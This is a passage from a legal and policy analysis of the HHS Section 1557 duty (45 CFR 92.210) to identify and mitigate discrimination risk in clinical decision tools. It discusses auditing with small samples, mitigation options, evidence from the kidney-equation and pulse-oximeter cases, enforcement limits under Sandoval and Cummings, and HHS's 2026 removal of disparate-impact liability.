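Pooling data helps most. If 30 of the hypothetical small hospitals combined their results, they would see 300 relevant cases a year instead of ten each, and would reach 385 in about 15 months. They would all have to use the same version of the tool and record the condition the same way. A hospital group can organise this more easily than 30 independent hospitals can, which may be one reason group members test more. It would be unfair to blame a clinic for not joining a pool when none exists, so professional associations or HHS may have to set one up.

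If there is no pool, the clinic can ask the vendor for its test results. It should ask how many patients with the condition were in each group and how large a gap the test could have missed, because "no significant difference" means little without those figures. Good results elsewhere may not carry over to the clinic's patients. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that a widely used sepsis model from the software company Epic performed far below its advertised level when outside researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The clinic should at least check that the vendor tested the tool on patients like the clinic's.

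The Joint Commission's AI certification covers bias reduction and monitoring, HIT Consultant (2026) reports, but a certificate cannot supply the missing patients.

If the clinic can get neither pooled data nor useful vendor results, it should record the limits of its own evidence. It might write that the tool missed four of the ten disabled patients who had the condition last year, which is consistent with a true miss rate of about 17 to 69 per cent. That is a better record than "no bias found", and it gives the clinic's doctors a reason not to rely on the tool alone for these patients.

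The clinic can also read the four missed patients' records in an afternoon. If two of them use wheelchairs and the tool filled in a standard weight because the clinic's scales could not weigh them, the clinic has found a fault without needing another 375 cases.

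## The duty to mitigate: what to do once a risk is found

A clinic that finds a standard weight entered in its wheelchair users' records can fix the fault by buying wheelchair-accessible scales. Most faults are harder to fix, and paragraph (c) of 92.210 does not specify what a hospital must do about them.

In its January 2025 letter, the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) suggested eight measures: written policies on using the tools, monitoring for harm and complaints, a register of the AI in use, human review with the power to override, staff training, a list of risky tools with a review of their past decisions, audits in real use, and telling patients about the tools. None of these changes the tool, although OCR's kidney example mentions switching to another equation. The table arranges a hospital's main options from the smallest change to the largest.

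| Option | What changes | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Warn and train staff | What staff know | Staff make the extra checks, and miss fewer patients in the affected group |
| Allow overrides | Single decisions | Reviewers catch a good share of the tool's mistakes in every group |
| Monitor results | Nothing, until someone acts | Someone repairs each fault found, and the gap then shrinks |
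| Change the threshold | Who qualifies | Fewer missed patients, at a tolerable cost in false alarms |
| Retrain or replace the tool | The score | Fewer errors on new patients, and better decisions about their care |
| Stop using the tool | The whole decision | Patients do at least as well under whatever takes its place |

The last column matters because most of these measures produce paperwork whether or not they help anyone. An attendance list shows that nurses went to a training session, but not that they treat patients differently.

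### Training staff to distrust a device

OCR's example of a flawed tool that hospitals cannot easily give up is the pulse oximeter, a finger clip that can overstate blood oxygen in patients with darker skin. OCR wrote that the error can delay or deny these patients' care. A blood sample from an artery is more accurate, but taking one is painful and slow. It also shows the oxygen level at only one moment, so a ward that monitors patients all night needs the clip.

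OCR therefore suggested that hospitals work around the error by teaching staff about it, requiring them to look for other signs that a patient is struggling to breathe, and auditing whether they do.

OCR gave the direction of the error but not its size, which can differ between devices. A hospital can measure the error in its own devices. Many seriously ill patients have arterial samples taken anyway, so an analyst can match each sample with the clip's reading from a few minutes earlier. The analyst then counts how often the clip showed a safe level when the blood sample did not, and compares that rate between patients with darker and lighter skin. Records usually give a patient's race but not their skin tone, which varies widely among people of the same race, so staff may have to start recording it. The comparison also leaves out patients who were never ill enough for an arterial sample.

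Repeating this count after the training would not show whether the training worked, because the clip would be as inaccurate as before. The hospital should instead measure how long staff take to recognise low oxygen when the clip misses it. If that time does not fall for patients with darker skin, the training has failed, even if many nurses attended.

The hospital could also change the threshold. Suppose staff give oxygen when the clip reads below 92 per cent, and a patient's true level is 90 but the clip shows 93 (invented figures). Raising the threshold to 94 for everybody would give this patient oxygen, but also some people who don't need it. The hospital would have to count both groups before deciding whether the new threshold was better.

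### A reviewer who rarely overrides

Adding a human reviewer is popular because it doesn't require changing the software. OCR's version requires a qualified professional who has a way to override the tool and report decisions that may be discriminatory. But a reviewer who almost always agrees with the tool may add no protection.

A low override rate does not prove that human review is failing, since a good tool seldom needs correcting. Suppose that an insurer's tool withholds approval from 1,000 requests a month, 100 of them wrongly. Two reviewers each look at all 1,000 and override 20. The first catches 18 of the wrong decisions and misses 82, while the second picks 20 requests at random and catches two. Both have an override rate of 2 per cent, but the first has corrected nine times as many errors.

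The insurer can find out which kind of reviewer it has by mixing old cases with known mistakes into the reviewer's normal work and counting how many mistakes the reviewer catches. It should count separately for each group of patients, because a reviewer may believe some patients more readily than others, and the reviewer's overrides would then add a bias of their own.

If the reviewer catches few mistakes, the way the job is set up may be the cause. Someone with thirty seconds per case, or with only the tool's score to look at, has little basis for disagreeing with the tool. Human review also does little to correct a fault that shows up only across many patients, unless somebody tells the reviewer what the fault is and which patients to look at again. An organisation that knows its reviewer misses most errors and changes nothing has not made a reasonable effort.

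### What studies of repaired models can establish

Hospitals that want to repair a model can draw on a large technical literature. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022, most of them about racial or ethnic bias. Researchers reported that their methods reduced bias in 30 of the studies, did not work in three, and had no visible effect in two.

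That success rate is less impressive than it looks. All 35 studies used existing records, and none tested a repaired model in real clinical use. Each research team chose its own definition of success, and none asked patients or clinicians how large a reduction in bias would matter. Teams whose methods failed may also have been less likely to publish. The review also lists the study of the cost-based score for extra help as one of the two with no visible effect, although those researchers removed most of the bias by changing what the score predicted.

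The studies don't show one best method either. Four removed characteristics such as race or sex from the model and five added them, and most studies of both kinds reported success. Others rebalanced the training data, penalised the model for unequal errors during training, or corrected its scores afterwards. Together they show that a developer can often reduce a chosen gap between groups on past data. A hospital can cite them as a reason to try a repair, but it still has to check whether the repair works on its own patients.

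Replacing a tool also means finding its other copies. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) cites an earlier study in which language models, when asked how to estimate kidney function, often gave the old race-based equations. Newer models may do better, but a hospital that has updated its laboratory software should also check its chatbots, wall charts and phone apps for the old equations.

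### Whether the new kidney equation changed care

The kidney equation is one of the few repaired tools that researchers have studied in practice. Cusick, Chertow and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough*, studied 547,194 adults who had a kidney blood test at Stanford Health Care in California between January 2019 and September 2023. Stanford switched to the 2021 equation on 1 December 2021. The researchers used an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before a change and compares it with what happened afterwards. They allowed nine months for the new equation to spread through Stanford's hospitals and clinics.

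As expected, Black patients' scores fell by 10 per cent on average, and other patients' scores rose by 5 per cent. Among Black patients, 18 per cent of results moved to a more severe stage of kidney disease. But the researchers found no change in how many patients doctors referred to kidney specialists or how often patients saw one. The table gives the rates per 10,000 Black patients in each quarter, followed in brackets by the range of values consistent with the data.

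| | With the 2021 equation | Projected without it |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 34 (29 to 39) | 38 (28 to 53) |
| Visits | 188 (175 to 201) | 189 (165 to 218) |

The results are consistent with anything from a 43 per cent fall in Black patients' referrals to a 23 per cent rise. For visits, the range is from a 17 per cent fall to a 17 per cent rise. These ranges are wide because only about 5 per cent of the patients were Black, and only 687 Black patients had a referral during the whole study. A very large improvement at Stanford is therefore unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

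There are also good reasons why referrals might not have changed. Doctors consider protein in the urine, diabetes and blood pressure as well as the score. More than half of the changes in stage were between the two mildest stages, where the score alone seldom justifies a referral. The typical wait between referral and appointment also grew from 32 days in 2019 to 100 days in 2023, although the researchers adjusted for this. In a policy brief, *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms* (2024), they concluded that changing the equation "does not move the needle" on inequality in kidney disease. That conclusion is too strong for a study of one health system with so few referrals of Black patients.

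Removing the race adjustment should affect a transplant list more, because a patient's waiting time starts by rule at a score of 20 or below. Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, compared the two years before the transplant network banned race-adjusted scores in July 2022 with the two years after.

| Black patients | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
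| New candidates who joined the list before starting dialysis | 25.4% | 28.6% |
| New candidates who qualified through a test result when they joined | 34.8% | 46.1% |
| Transplant recipients who had not yet started dialysis | 11.5% | 15.0% |

All three changes are in the direction the network wanted, but the ban may not be the only cause, because the order to restore lost waiting time took effect during the same period. Black candidates' chance of a transplant from a deceased donor within a year of listing also rose by 3.2 percentage points, from 23.7 to 26.9 per cent, but the chance rose just as much for Asian candidates, who had nothing to gain from the ban.

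After six months the network had found no large change, with 6,605 Black candidates joining the list before the ban and 6,629 after it, according to *Six-month monitoring report for OPTN race-neutral eGFR calculations requirement now available* from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network. *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2023) still reported "no large changes" in the make-up of the list after a year. A hospital that judged a similar repair after six months might have given up on it too early.

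The evidence is better for restoring lost waiting time. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) reports that Black candidates received more transplants afterward, with no significant change for others. But *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) found that 104 of 274 potentially eligible patients at a Chicago hospital did not get their waiting time restored because the hospital lacked their old test results.

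Evidence about patients' health is weaker still. *Time to Hyperkalemia and Other Outcomes Post-Implementation of the 2021 CKD-EPI Creatinine* (Baker, Goodwin Cartwright and colleagues, 2024) compared 261,774 people first diagnosed with kidney disease in 2021 or 2022. Those diagnosed in 2022, after the kidney organisations had recommended the new equation, were less likely to develop dangerously high potassium within a year. But the improvement was larger among patients who were not Black. The new equation makes these patients less likely to be diagnosed, so those who were diagnosed in 2022 should have been sicker than those diagnosed in 2021. Something else probably changed between the two years.

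### When the score changes but the care does not

If the Stanford result is right, the hospital's Black patients saw specialists no more often after it removed race from its equation. Whether removing race satisfies paragraph (c) depends on why their specialist visits did not increase.

In its kidney example, OCR described the aim of mitigation in terms of the services patients receive. If doctors were already ignoring the race adjustment, or few patients were near a threshold, the tool was doing little harm and the switch was enough. A hospital does not breach (c) just because its repair made less difference than it expected.

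Adopting the new score is only part of a reasonable effort if the hospital knows that something is blocking the benefit. Doctors may still add the old adjustment in their heads, or the specialist clinic may be full. In those cases, the hospital should also look at the next step in the patient's care. *Implementation of a quality improvement strategy to increase outpatient kidney transplant referrals* describes a small pilot that did this. The pilot left the score unchanged and made it easier for kidney specialists to spot patients who might qualify for a transplant and to refer them. Referrals rose significantly.

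More referrals can lengthen waiting times. When laboratories in the Canadian province of Manitoba began reporting the eGFR automatically, referrals rose from about 116 to 152 a month, according to *Evaluating the implementation strategy for estimated glomerular filtration rate reporting in Manitoba*. Within six months, the median wait for an urgent appointment grew from 70 to 150 days. A hospital that changes a score should therefore track waiting times as well as referrals.

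A hospital can meet the duty as soon as it makes a change it reasonably expects to improve care. If its own figures later show no improvement, it has notice that the risk may remain and should find out why.

### The least harmful tool available

Sometimes every available design harms somebody. The 2021 kidney equation leaves some people undiagnosed, as Williams objects, and an imperfect tool often cannot equalise every kind of error. Under the philosophical principle that "ought implies can", nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so (c) cannot require a hospital to find a tool that harms no group.

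A duty to mitigate can require a hospital to choose the least harmful tool it can get, which differs from a duty to eliminate disparity. In an invented example, a hospital treats 1,000 patients from a minority group and 4,000 others, and counts how many suffer serious harm under each option.

| Option | Minority patients harmed | Other patients harmed | Total | Gap between the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
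| Current tool | 40 (4%) | 60 (1.5%) | 100 | 2.5 points |
| Alternative tool | 25 (2.5%) | 70 (1.75%) | 95 | 0.75 points |
| No tool | 50 (5%) | 200 (5%) | 250 | None |

A duty to eliminate disparity would make the hospital switch the tool off, which would be worse for both groups, whereas a duty to choose the least harmful tool would lead it to adopt the alternative. The alternative harms 15 fewer minority patients and 10 more of the other patients. A gap remains, but the hospital can defend the choice because both the total harm and the gap are smaller. If the alternative had harmed 40 more of the other patients, the decision would have been much harder, and the hospital would have needed to explain how it weighed the two groups.

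A duty to eliminate disparity would also hold hospitals responsible for causes they cannot address by changing a score. In a study reported by Healio (2021), Chu and colleagues found that dropping the race term would make many Black patients eligible for a transplant much sooner. But Black patients would still have had less time to get a transplant before needing dialysis, because their disease progressed faster. The researchers thought better equations were unlikely to remedy that. Hospitals may have other reasons to address those causes, but paragraph (c) concerns the risk from using the tool.

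"Available" should mean that somebody has tested the alternative and the hospital can obtain it at a cost proportionate to the harm. What is available changes over time and can differ between patients. A hospital that cannot afford the cystatin C test for everyone could order it only for patients close to a threshold, where a small error in the kidney score changes the decision.

### A fix that uses race openly

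Some repairs take race into account. A hospital could put race back into a cancer score that underestimates Black patients' risk, or set a higher oxygen threshold only for Black patients. But paragraph (a) prohibits racial discrimination, and OCR warned in its letter that it may scrutinize the use of race more closely than inputs such as age.

OCR cannot have meant that any attention to race is unlawful, because it advises warning staff about oximeter readings for patients of colour. It would still be sensible to look first for a repair that applies to all patients, such as the higher oxygen threshold. Measuring skin tone would locate the error more precisely than using race would, but it would raise the same legal question, because 92.210 also protects colour.

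If a general repair would leave much of the harm in place or cause a lot of unnecessary treatment, the hospital has a reasonable case for a targeted one. The case is strongest for an extra check, such as asking a nurse to examine a patient whose reading is likely to be wrong. The check takes little away from other patients, and the nurse still bases the decision on the individual patient's condition. The case is weaker for giving one group priority for scarce beds, because other patients then wait longer. In both cases, the hospital should measure the error before correcting for it, and stop correcting once a better device removes the error.

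### What to record when a flawed tool stays in use

A hospital will often have good reasons to go on using a tool that it knows to be flawed. OCR said that it may judge mitigation by the context, the steps taken to understand the risk, the provider's size and its policies on complaints. A short record made at the time is the best evidence on all of these. For the oximeter, it might look like this (all details invented):

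| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Known fault | Clip showed a safe level when blood oxygen was low in 9 of 120 patients with darker skin and 5 of 200 with lighter skin |
| Alternatives rejected | Newer clip, no better in our test; arterial samples for everyone, too invasive |
| Safeguard | Nurses count breaths and check for distress before relying on a normal reading |
| Measure of success | Time taken to recognise low oxygen that the clip missed, by skin tone, every three months |
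| Person responsible | Head of nursing, who can withdraw the device |
| Next review | 1 June 2027, or sooner if a better device appears or a patient is harmed |

The entry on rejected alternatives should include the option of using no tool at all. The hospital should also record whether it has told patients about the fault, as OCR suggested, and what it has done about past decisions. Correcting the tool does not help a patient whom staff sent home last month because of a false reading. If the hospital can identify such patients from its records at reasonable cost, it should contact those who may still need care.

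## Who can enforce the duty, and against what kind of discrimination

A patient whom staff sent home because of a false reading can complain to the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR), sue under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, or sue for negligence. All of these are harder than they look, and in July 2026 HHS stopped treating unintended racial harm as a breach of its race discrimination rules. The wording of 92.210 is the same as in 2024, but its enforcement is now more limited.

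### A complaint to OCR

According to HHS's *Filing a Complaint* (2015), people can complain if they feel that a health provider has unlawfully discriminated against them or someone else. They normally have 180 days, although OCR can extend the deadline. That may be long enough for a patient turned away by a receptionist, but if a score ranks a patient too low, the patient may never learn that the score exists. OCR can also review an organisation without waiting for a complaint.

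Section 1557 relies on the enforcement systems of four older laws, as eCFR's *Enforcement mechanisms* sets out: Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (race, colour and national origin), Title IX of the Education Amendments of 1972 (sex), Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 (disability) and the Age Discrimination Act of 1975. Most complaints follow the Title VI procedure. OCR collects records and questions staff, and if it finds a breach, it must first try to persuade the organisation to comply. Cases often end in an agreement to change policies, train staff and report back.

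If persuasion fails, OCR can ask the Justice Department to sue or begin proceedings to end the organisation's federal funding. The organisation can demand a hearing first, and HHS must then report to Congress and wait 30 days before stopping the money. OCR has no scale of fines for smaller breaches. The threat of losing funds can work, as it did in 1966, when many Southern hospitals desegregated to qualify for the new Medicare programme. But few hospitals could survive without Medicare, and closing one would hurt the patients OCR is trying to protect, so the threat is not very credible against a hospital that did too little to test a risk score.

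No OCR finding or settlement under 92.210 is publicly known as of December 2026. In spring 2025, the American College of Radiology warned that HHS's intentions had become less clear after the department reorganised and took several compliance resources offline. OCR is still active in other areas. On 8 September 2026 it announced an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over the care of a deaf emergency patient (HHS (2026)) and a finding that Duke's medical school had violated Title VI and Section 1557 in its admissions (HHS (2026)). Neither case was about a decision tool, but the Duke finding shows that OCR will use Section 1557 against what it regards as deliberate racial discrimination.

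### What a patient can sue for

Patients can also sue a covered entity under Section 1557, but two Supreme Court decisions limit what they can gain. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), Martha Sandoval challenged Alabama's policy of giving its driving licence tests only in English. She relied on a Justice Department regulation under Title VI that prohibited practices with a discriminatory effect, whatever the intent. The court ruled five to four that private individuals could not enforce that regulation, because Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. It assumed, without deciding, that the regulation was valid. The National Law Review's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (2026) explains that this left effects-based claims under Title VI to the government.

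Jane Cummings, who was deaf and legally blind, asked a physiotherapy provider in Texas for a sign language interpreter, and it refused. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), the Supreme Court accepted that she could sue under Section 504 and Section 1557, but held that neither law allowed damages for emotional distress. The Court treated federal funding as a kind of contract, and courts do not usually award such damages for breach of contract.

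In a hypothetical example, a hospital's score ranks a disabled patient too low. She spends $3,000 on care that the hospital should have provided, and she worries about her health for several months. Even if she proves discrimination, the only money she can claim is the $3,000, which would not pay for a statistician to examine the score. She could also ask the court to order the hospital to stop using the score.

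Lawyers still dispute whether Section 1557 lets patients sue over disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms one group more than others. Some early rulings treated Section 1557 as a new health care law with a single standard for every protected characteristic. Most later rulings apply the older civil rights law covering the characteristic at issue, so *Sandoval* bars private suits over disparate impact based on race.

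Disability claims have a better chance, but the result can depend on where the patient lives. CHLPI (2025), a Harvard health law centre, describes a case in which people with HIV challenged an insurance plan that made them use mail-order pharmacies. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court covering western states, let the disability claim proceed in 2020 because the plan might have denied them meaningful access to their benefit. A year earlier, the Sixth Circuit had rejected a very similar claim, holding that Section 504 does not cover disparate impact. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the Ninth Circuit case, but the parties dropped it in November 2021.

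To win damages, a disabled patient must usually also prove deliberate indifference, meaning that the hospital knew its conduct was likely to violate the patient's rights and did nothing. An audit report that managers read and ignored would be strong evidence of this. A hospital that never audited its tool would have a better defence, because constructive notice is normally not enough to show deliberate indifference, although OCR can take it into account. The objection that the law rewards ignorance therefore applies more strongly to private suits than to OCR investigations.

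### "Reasonable efforts" in child welfare

None of this lets a patient sue just because a hospital failed to list its tools or reduce a risk. Under *Sandoval*, private individuals can enforce a regulation only as far as it applies the statute's ban on discrimination. The duties to identify and mitigate in paragraphs (b) and (c) go beyond that ban, since a hospital can break them before it has discriminated against anybody.

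The phrase "reasonable efforts" creates a second problem, as *Suter v. Artist M.* (1992) illustrates. A 1980 federal law gave states money for foster care if they had a plan promising reasonable efforts to keep children with their families or return them. Children in Illinois sued because the state was slow to assign them caseworkers. The trial judge ordered it to do so within three working days, and an appeals court agreed.

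The Supreme Court reversed, seven to two. The law contained no guidance on how to measure reasonable efforts, and HHS's regulations listed services that a State might offer but left the choice to the State. The court concluded that Congress had required States to have an approved plan but had not given each child a right to enforce the plan's promise. Congress softened other parts of the ruling in 1994 but left that result unchanged.

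A hospital would cite *Suter* if a patient tried to enforce (b) or (c). The patient could reply that 92.210 binds the hospital directly, not through a State plan, and that OCR has listed factors for judging the hospital's efforts. Both distinctions are fair, but neither overcomes *Sandoval*.

The phrase "reasonable efforts" still had meaning after *Suter*. HHS could still withhold money from a State that broke its promise, and judges in child welfare cases routinely decide whether an agency made reasonable efforts for a particular family. They can because they have the facts of one case in front of them. OCR would be in a similar position if it investigated one hospital's use of one score. But if OCR does not investigate, nobody else can enforce (b) and (c) directly.

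### Proving that an audit would have helped

Negligence law avoids these limits because the patient does not have to prove discrimination and can claim for pain and suffering as well as financial loss. But causation is difficult to prove, because the patient has to show that a reasonable audit would have found the fault, that the hospital would have corrected it in time, that the corrected score would have changed the patient's care, and that the change would have prevented the injury.

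Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the first three steps was 80 per cent likely, given the one before, and the last was 70 per cent likely. The chance that all four would have happened is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 36 per cent, even though each step was probable. Courts normally require a claimant to show that the defendant's carelessness more likely than not caused the injury, so this patient should lose.

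Some States allow a patient to claim for a lost chance of a better outcome, while others reject such claims. Massachusetts's highest court allowed them for medical malpractice in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008). If the injury cost the patient $50,000, a 36 per cent chance of avoiding it would be worth about $18,000. *Matsuyama* was about a doctor who failed to diagnose a patient's cancer, so a court would have to extend the idea to a hospital that failed to check its software.

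A missing audit also leaves the patient with little evidence. The hospital has no test results and the vendor may refuse to disclose how the score works, so an expert would have to reconstruct both. Claims are more practical when the fault is visible in a formula and a fixed rule turns the score into a decision, as with the kidney equation and the transplant list.

### The suits over transplant waiting time

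In April 2023 Anthony Randall, a Black man waiting for a kidney in Los Angeles, sued UNOS, which ran the transplant network, and Cedars-Sinai, his hospital. In *Randall v. UNOS*, he alleged that the race adjustment had reduced his credited waiting time, and sought to represent other Black patients in the same position. As of December 2026, there is no publicly known final ruling on whether the adjustment was unlawful, and no publicly known court award of damages for it.

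UNOS argues in its defence that its policy did not tell hospitals to include race. That is a reasonable point about who chose the equation, but UNOS set the threshold of 20 and accepted race-adjusted scores as proof that a patient had not reached it. A hospital can also blame its laboratory. When several organisations contribute to a decision, a patient may have to sue all of them to find out which was responsible.

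Lost waiting time is easier to prove than the harm it caused. The network has already restored waiting time to many patients, so a patient who wants damages must show how the delay harmed them, such as by adding a year on dialysis. That depends on when a suitable kidney would have become available, which depends on blood type and other factors as well as waiting time. Patients whose old test results have disappeared would struggle to prove even the lost time.

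Most of the delay also happened before 92.210 existed, so these patients have to rely on the general ban on discrimination or on state law. Their cases will do little to clarify what counts as reasonable efforts.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

| Date | Event | Effect on 92.210 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | A court struck down gender-identity provisions of the 2024 rule in *Tennessee v. Kennedy* | None directly |
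| 10 December 2025 | The Justice Department ended disparate-impact liability in its own Title VI regulations | None directly, but HHS later did the same |
| 26 January 2026 | OCR withdrew or disavowed several older documents | None; its letter on decision tools was not among them |
| 2 June 2026 | HHS published a notice about the *Tennessee* judgment | Confirmed that the rest of the rule remained in force |
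| 23 July 2026 | HHS ended disparate-impact liability in its Title VI regulations | Weakened protection against unintended racial harm |

The *Tennessee* court ruled that HHS had exceeded its authority by reading the ban on sex discrimination to cover gender identity, so OCR will probably not treat a tool as measuring sex just because it records gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) lists the provisions that the court struck down, and 92.210 is not one of them. In a press release about the notice, HHS promised to keep enforcing the protections for race, colour, national origin, age and disability, and the protections against sex discrimination that the judgment did not affect.

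OCR's January 2025 letter on decision tools, which explained how to identify and mitigate risk, also seems to remain in effect. HHS's *Rescission of Office for Civil Rights Documents under Executive Order 14192* (2026) withdraws letters about abortion and foster care and guidance on fair access to COVID vaccines, but not this letter, and no notice withdrawing it is known as of December 2026. The previous administration issued it ten days before leaving office, and the letter's advice about unintended racial harm now fits badly with HHS's policy. A hospital can still use the letter as a guide to sensible effort, but the present OCR might not judge a case the same way.

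The July rule matters most. According to LeadingAge, which represents aged-care providers, HHS removed its ban on methods "which have the effect" of discriminating by race, colour or national origin. It also removed a provision that let organisations give race special consideration to reach underserved groups. HHS issued the rule without first seeking public comment.

The Section 1557 regulations adopt the specific prohibitions in HHS's Title VI regulations by reference, so deleting a prohibition from the Title VI regulations probably deletes it from both. LeadingAge, however, describes the change as limited to Title VI. HHS has left the equivalent disability provisions in place.

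### HHS's reasons and its critics' replies

HHS argued that its old regulations went further than Title VI, which it reads as prohibiting only intentional discrimination. It also thought the regulations encouraged organisations to balance their figures by race to avoid trouble with regulators. OCR's director, Paula Stannard, said in HHS's announcement that the office would not pressure hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". The Department of Justice (2025) had similarly described its own change as bringing its regulations into line with the statute.

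*The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* (Rosenbaum, 2026) argues that the Justice Department misrepresents the law. Title VI bans "discrimination" without mentioning intent, and the first regulations, which officials wrote soon after Congress passed it, also covered harmful effects. Rosenbaum adds that a programme for the whole population cannot succeed if neutral rules exclude some people, and that Section 1557 was built on the same idea.

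She is right about the wording of Title VI, but *Sandoval* is a serious obstacle. In that case the Supreme Court said it was "beyond dispute" that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, as quoted in another department's April 2026 rule in the Federal Register. According to the same quotation, no party disagreed, so the court never heard a full argument on the point. Still, lower courts have followed *Sandoval* for 25 years, and Congress has not changed the law.

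The critics have a stronger case about the practical effects. The National Health Law Program said that the Justice Department's rule created a "profound enforcement gap". Representative Bobby Scott made a similar objection to the HHS rule in House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Scott Statement on ED and HHS Eliminating Disparate Impact Provisions*. He argued that intent is often harder to show than impact, and gave the example of apparently "colorblind" AI worsening gaps in Black mothers' health.

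HHS's worry about racial balancing also applies less to decision tools than to admissions, for example. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a score used to select patients for extra help, and changing what the score predicted removed most of the bias without any quota. An effects-based rule is much less likely to push a hospital towards crude balancing if it is based on whether equally ill patients get the same score, rather than only on how many people from each group get a service.

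### Which tools are still within reach

OCR at HHS will still consider statistics alongside other evidence of intent. Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues (2025) expect in *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* that the Justice Department may also infer intent from different outcomes by race. The options now open to OCR and patients depend on which protected characteristic is involved and whether the tool uses it openly.

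| Tool | Can OCR act? | Can a patient sue under Section 1557? |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney equation with a race term | Yes | Probably |
| Spending-based score that ranks Black patients too low | Only with evidence of intent | Only with evidence of intent |
| Spending-based score that ranks disabled patients too low | Yes, if it denies them meaningful access | Depends on the court |
| Cancer score with race added to improve accuracy | Yes | Probably |

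The race term in the old kidney equation explicitly treats patients differently by race, so a patient should not have to prove that anyone disliked Black people. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Supreme Court took this view of an employer that barred fertile women from jobs involving lead, holding that a good motive does not make an openly discriminatory policy neutral. Courts examine racial classifications very strictly. A hospital could argue that the race term was a statistical correction that made the score more accurate for Black patients, but it would be hard to show that the term was necessary when a tested equation without race had been available since 2021.

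The spending-based score has no race term, so whether using it is intentional discrimination depends on why spending was chosen. A developer who chose it to keep Black patients out would be discriminating intentionally by proxy, but one who chose it because insurers already had the data would not. Even a hospital that learned of the racial gap and kept the score might not be liable for intentional discrimination, since the Supreme Court held in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) that intent means acting because of a harmful effect and not merely in spite of it. Knowing about the gap and refusing an easy repair without a reason would be some evidence of intent, but probably not enough alone.

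Paragraph (c) of 92.210, which requires hospitals to mitigate the "risk of discrimination", now has a similar problem. If racial discrimination means only intentional discrimination, a hospital could argue that an innocently designed score carries no such risk, even if it ranks many Black patients too low. OCR could reply that HHS wrote (c) in 2024 with unintended bias in mind and has not amended it. Under the present policy, the hospital is more likely to win that argument, and OCR may not want to make its reply.

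Disabled patients keep more legal protection from the same score. If the score ranks them too low because they have had trouble getting to appointments and so have cost less, OCR can still ask whether they have meaningful access to the extra help. A hospital that compares equally ill patients with and without disabilities can add race to the comparison at little extra cost, though the law now gives it less reason to.

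Adding race to the cancer score corrects an error that affects Black patients, but it also openly treats patients differently by race. An administration that objects to sorting patients by race could find the repaired score easier to challenge than the spending-based one. The July rule also removed the provision on special consideration, which a hospital might have cited in its defence. The hospital would need strong evidence that using race improved patients' care and that no other input could do the same job.

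State laws may still prohibit unequal effects that HHS no longer pursues.

### Whether HHS had the power to write the duty

A hospital under investigation might also argue that (b) and (c) are invalid. Until 2024, courts generally accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* on 28 June 2024, a week before the ban in paragraph (a) took effect. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, although they can consider the agency's reasoning. If Congress has given the agency discretion, judges must check that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion.

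Section 1557 allows HHS to make regulations to "implement" the ban on discrimination. HHS would argue that the ban is hard to implement if hospitals do not know which of their tools use race or disability, and that requiring them to check is an ordinary way to prevent violations. The hospital would answer that Congress prohibited discrimination but did not require anyone to search for it. That answer is stronger for race than for disability, because a duty to reduce unintended racial harm goes further than a statute that prohibits only intentional racial discrimination. The duty to list tools with a race input looks safer, since such tools may explicitly treat patients differently by race.

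In February 2025, Stevens (2025) noted in *Health AI and Nondiscrimination Due Diligence* that no court had addressed whether the duty would survive *Loper Bright*, and thought the new administration would probably abandon it. HHS has not repealed the duty, and no ruling on the question is known as of December 2026. But the *Tennessee* judgment shows that a court will strike down parts of the same rule if it thinks HHS exceeded its authority.

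*Loper Bright* could also make HHS's July rule harder to defend, because HHS's new reading of Title VI gets no automatic deference either. The Supreme Court said that an agency's interpretation is especially useful if it dates from around the time of the law and has stayed consistent. The interpretation in the first Title VI regulations, as Rosenbaum recounts it, fits that description better than a reading HHS adopted in 2026. But a court would still have to address *Sandoval*, which only the Supreme Court can overrule.

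If a court struck down (b) and (c), Section 1557 would still prohibit discrimination, and a hospital using the old kidney equation could still be liable. But the hospital would no longer have a federal duty to find out which equation it uses.

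## Turning the standard into specific requirements

Specifying what "reasonable efforts" involve would make 92.210 easier for hospitals to follow and for OCR to enforce. Regulators and lawmakers have tried to make similar duties more exact by writing detailed orders after a company had failed, giving credit for following recognised practice, offering a legal presumption or defence to organisations that took certain steps, or requiring the same test of everyone.

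### Orders after a failure

LabMD was a small Atlanta laboratory that tested patients' samples for cancer. A file-sharing program that its billing manager had installed on a work computer exposed the personal details of about 9,300 patients. In 2016, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information.

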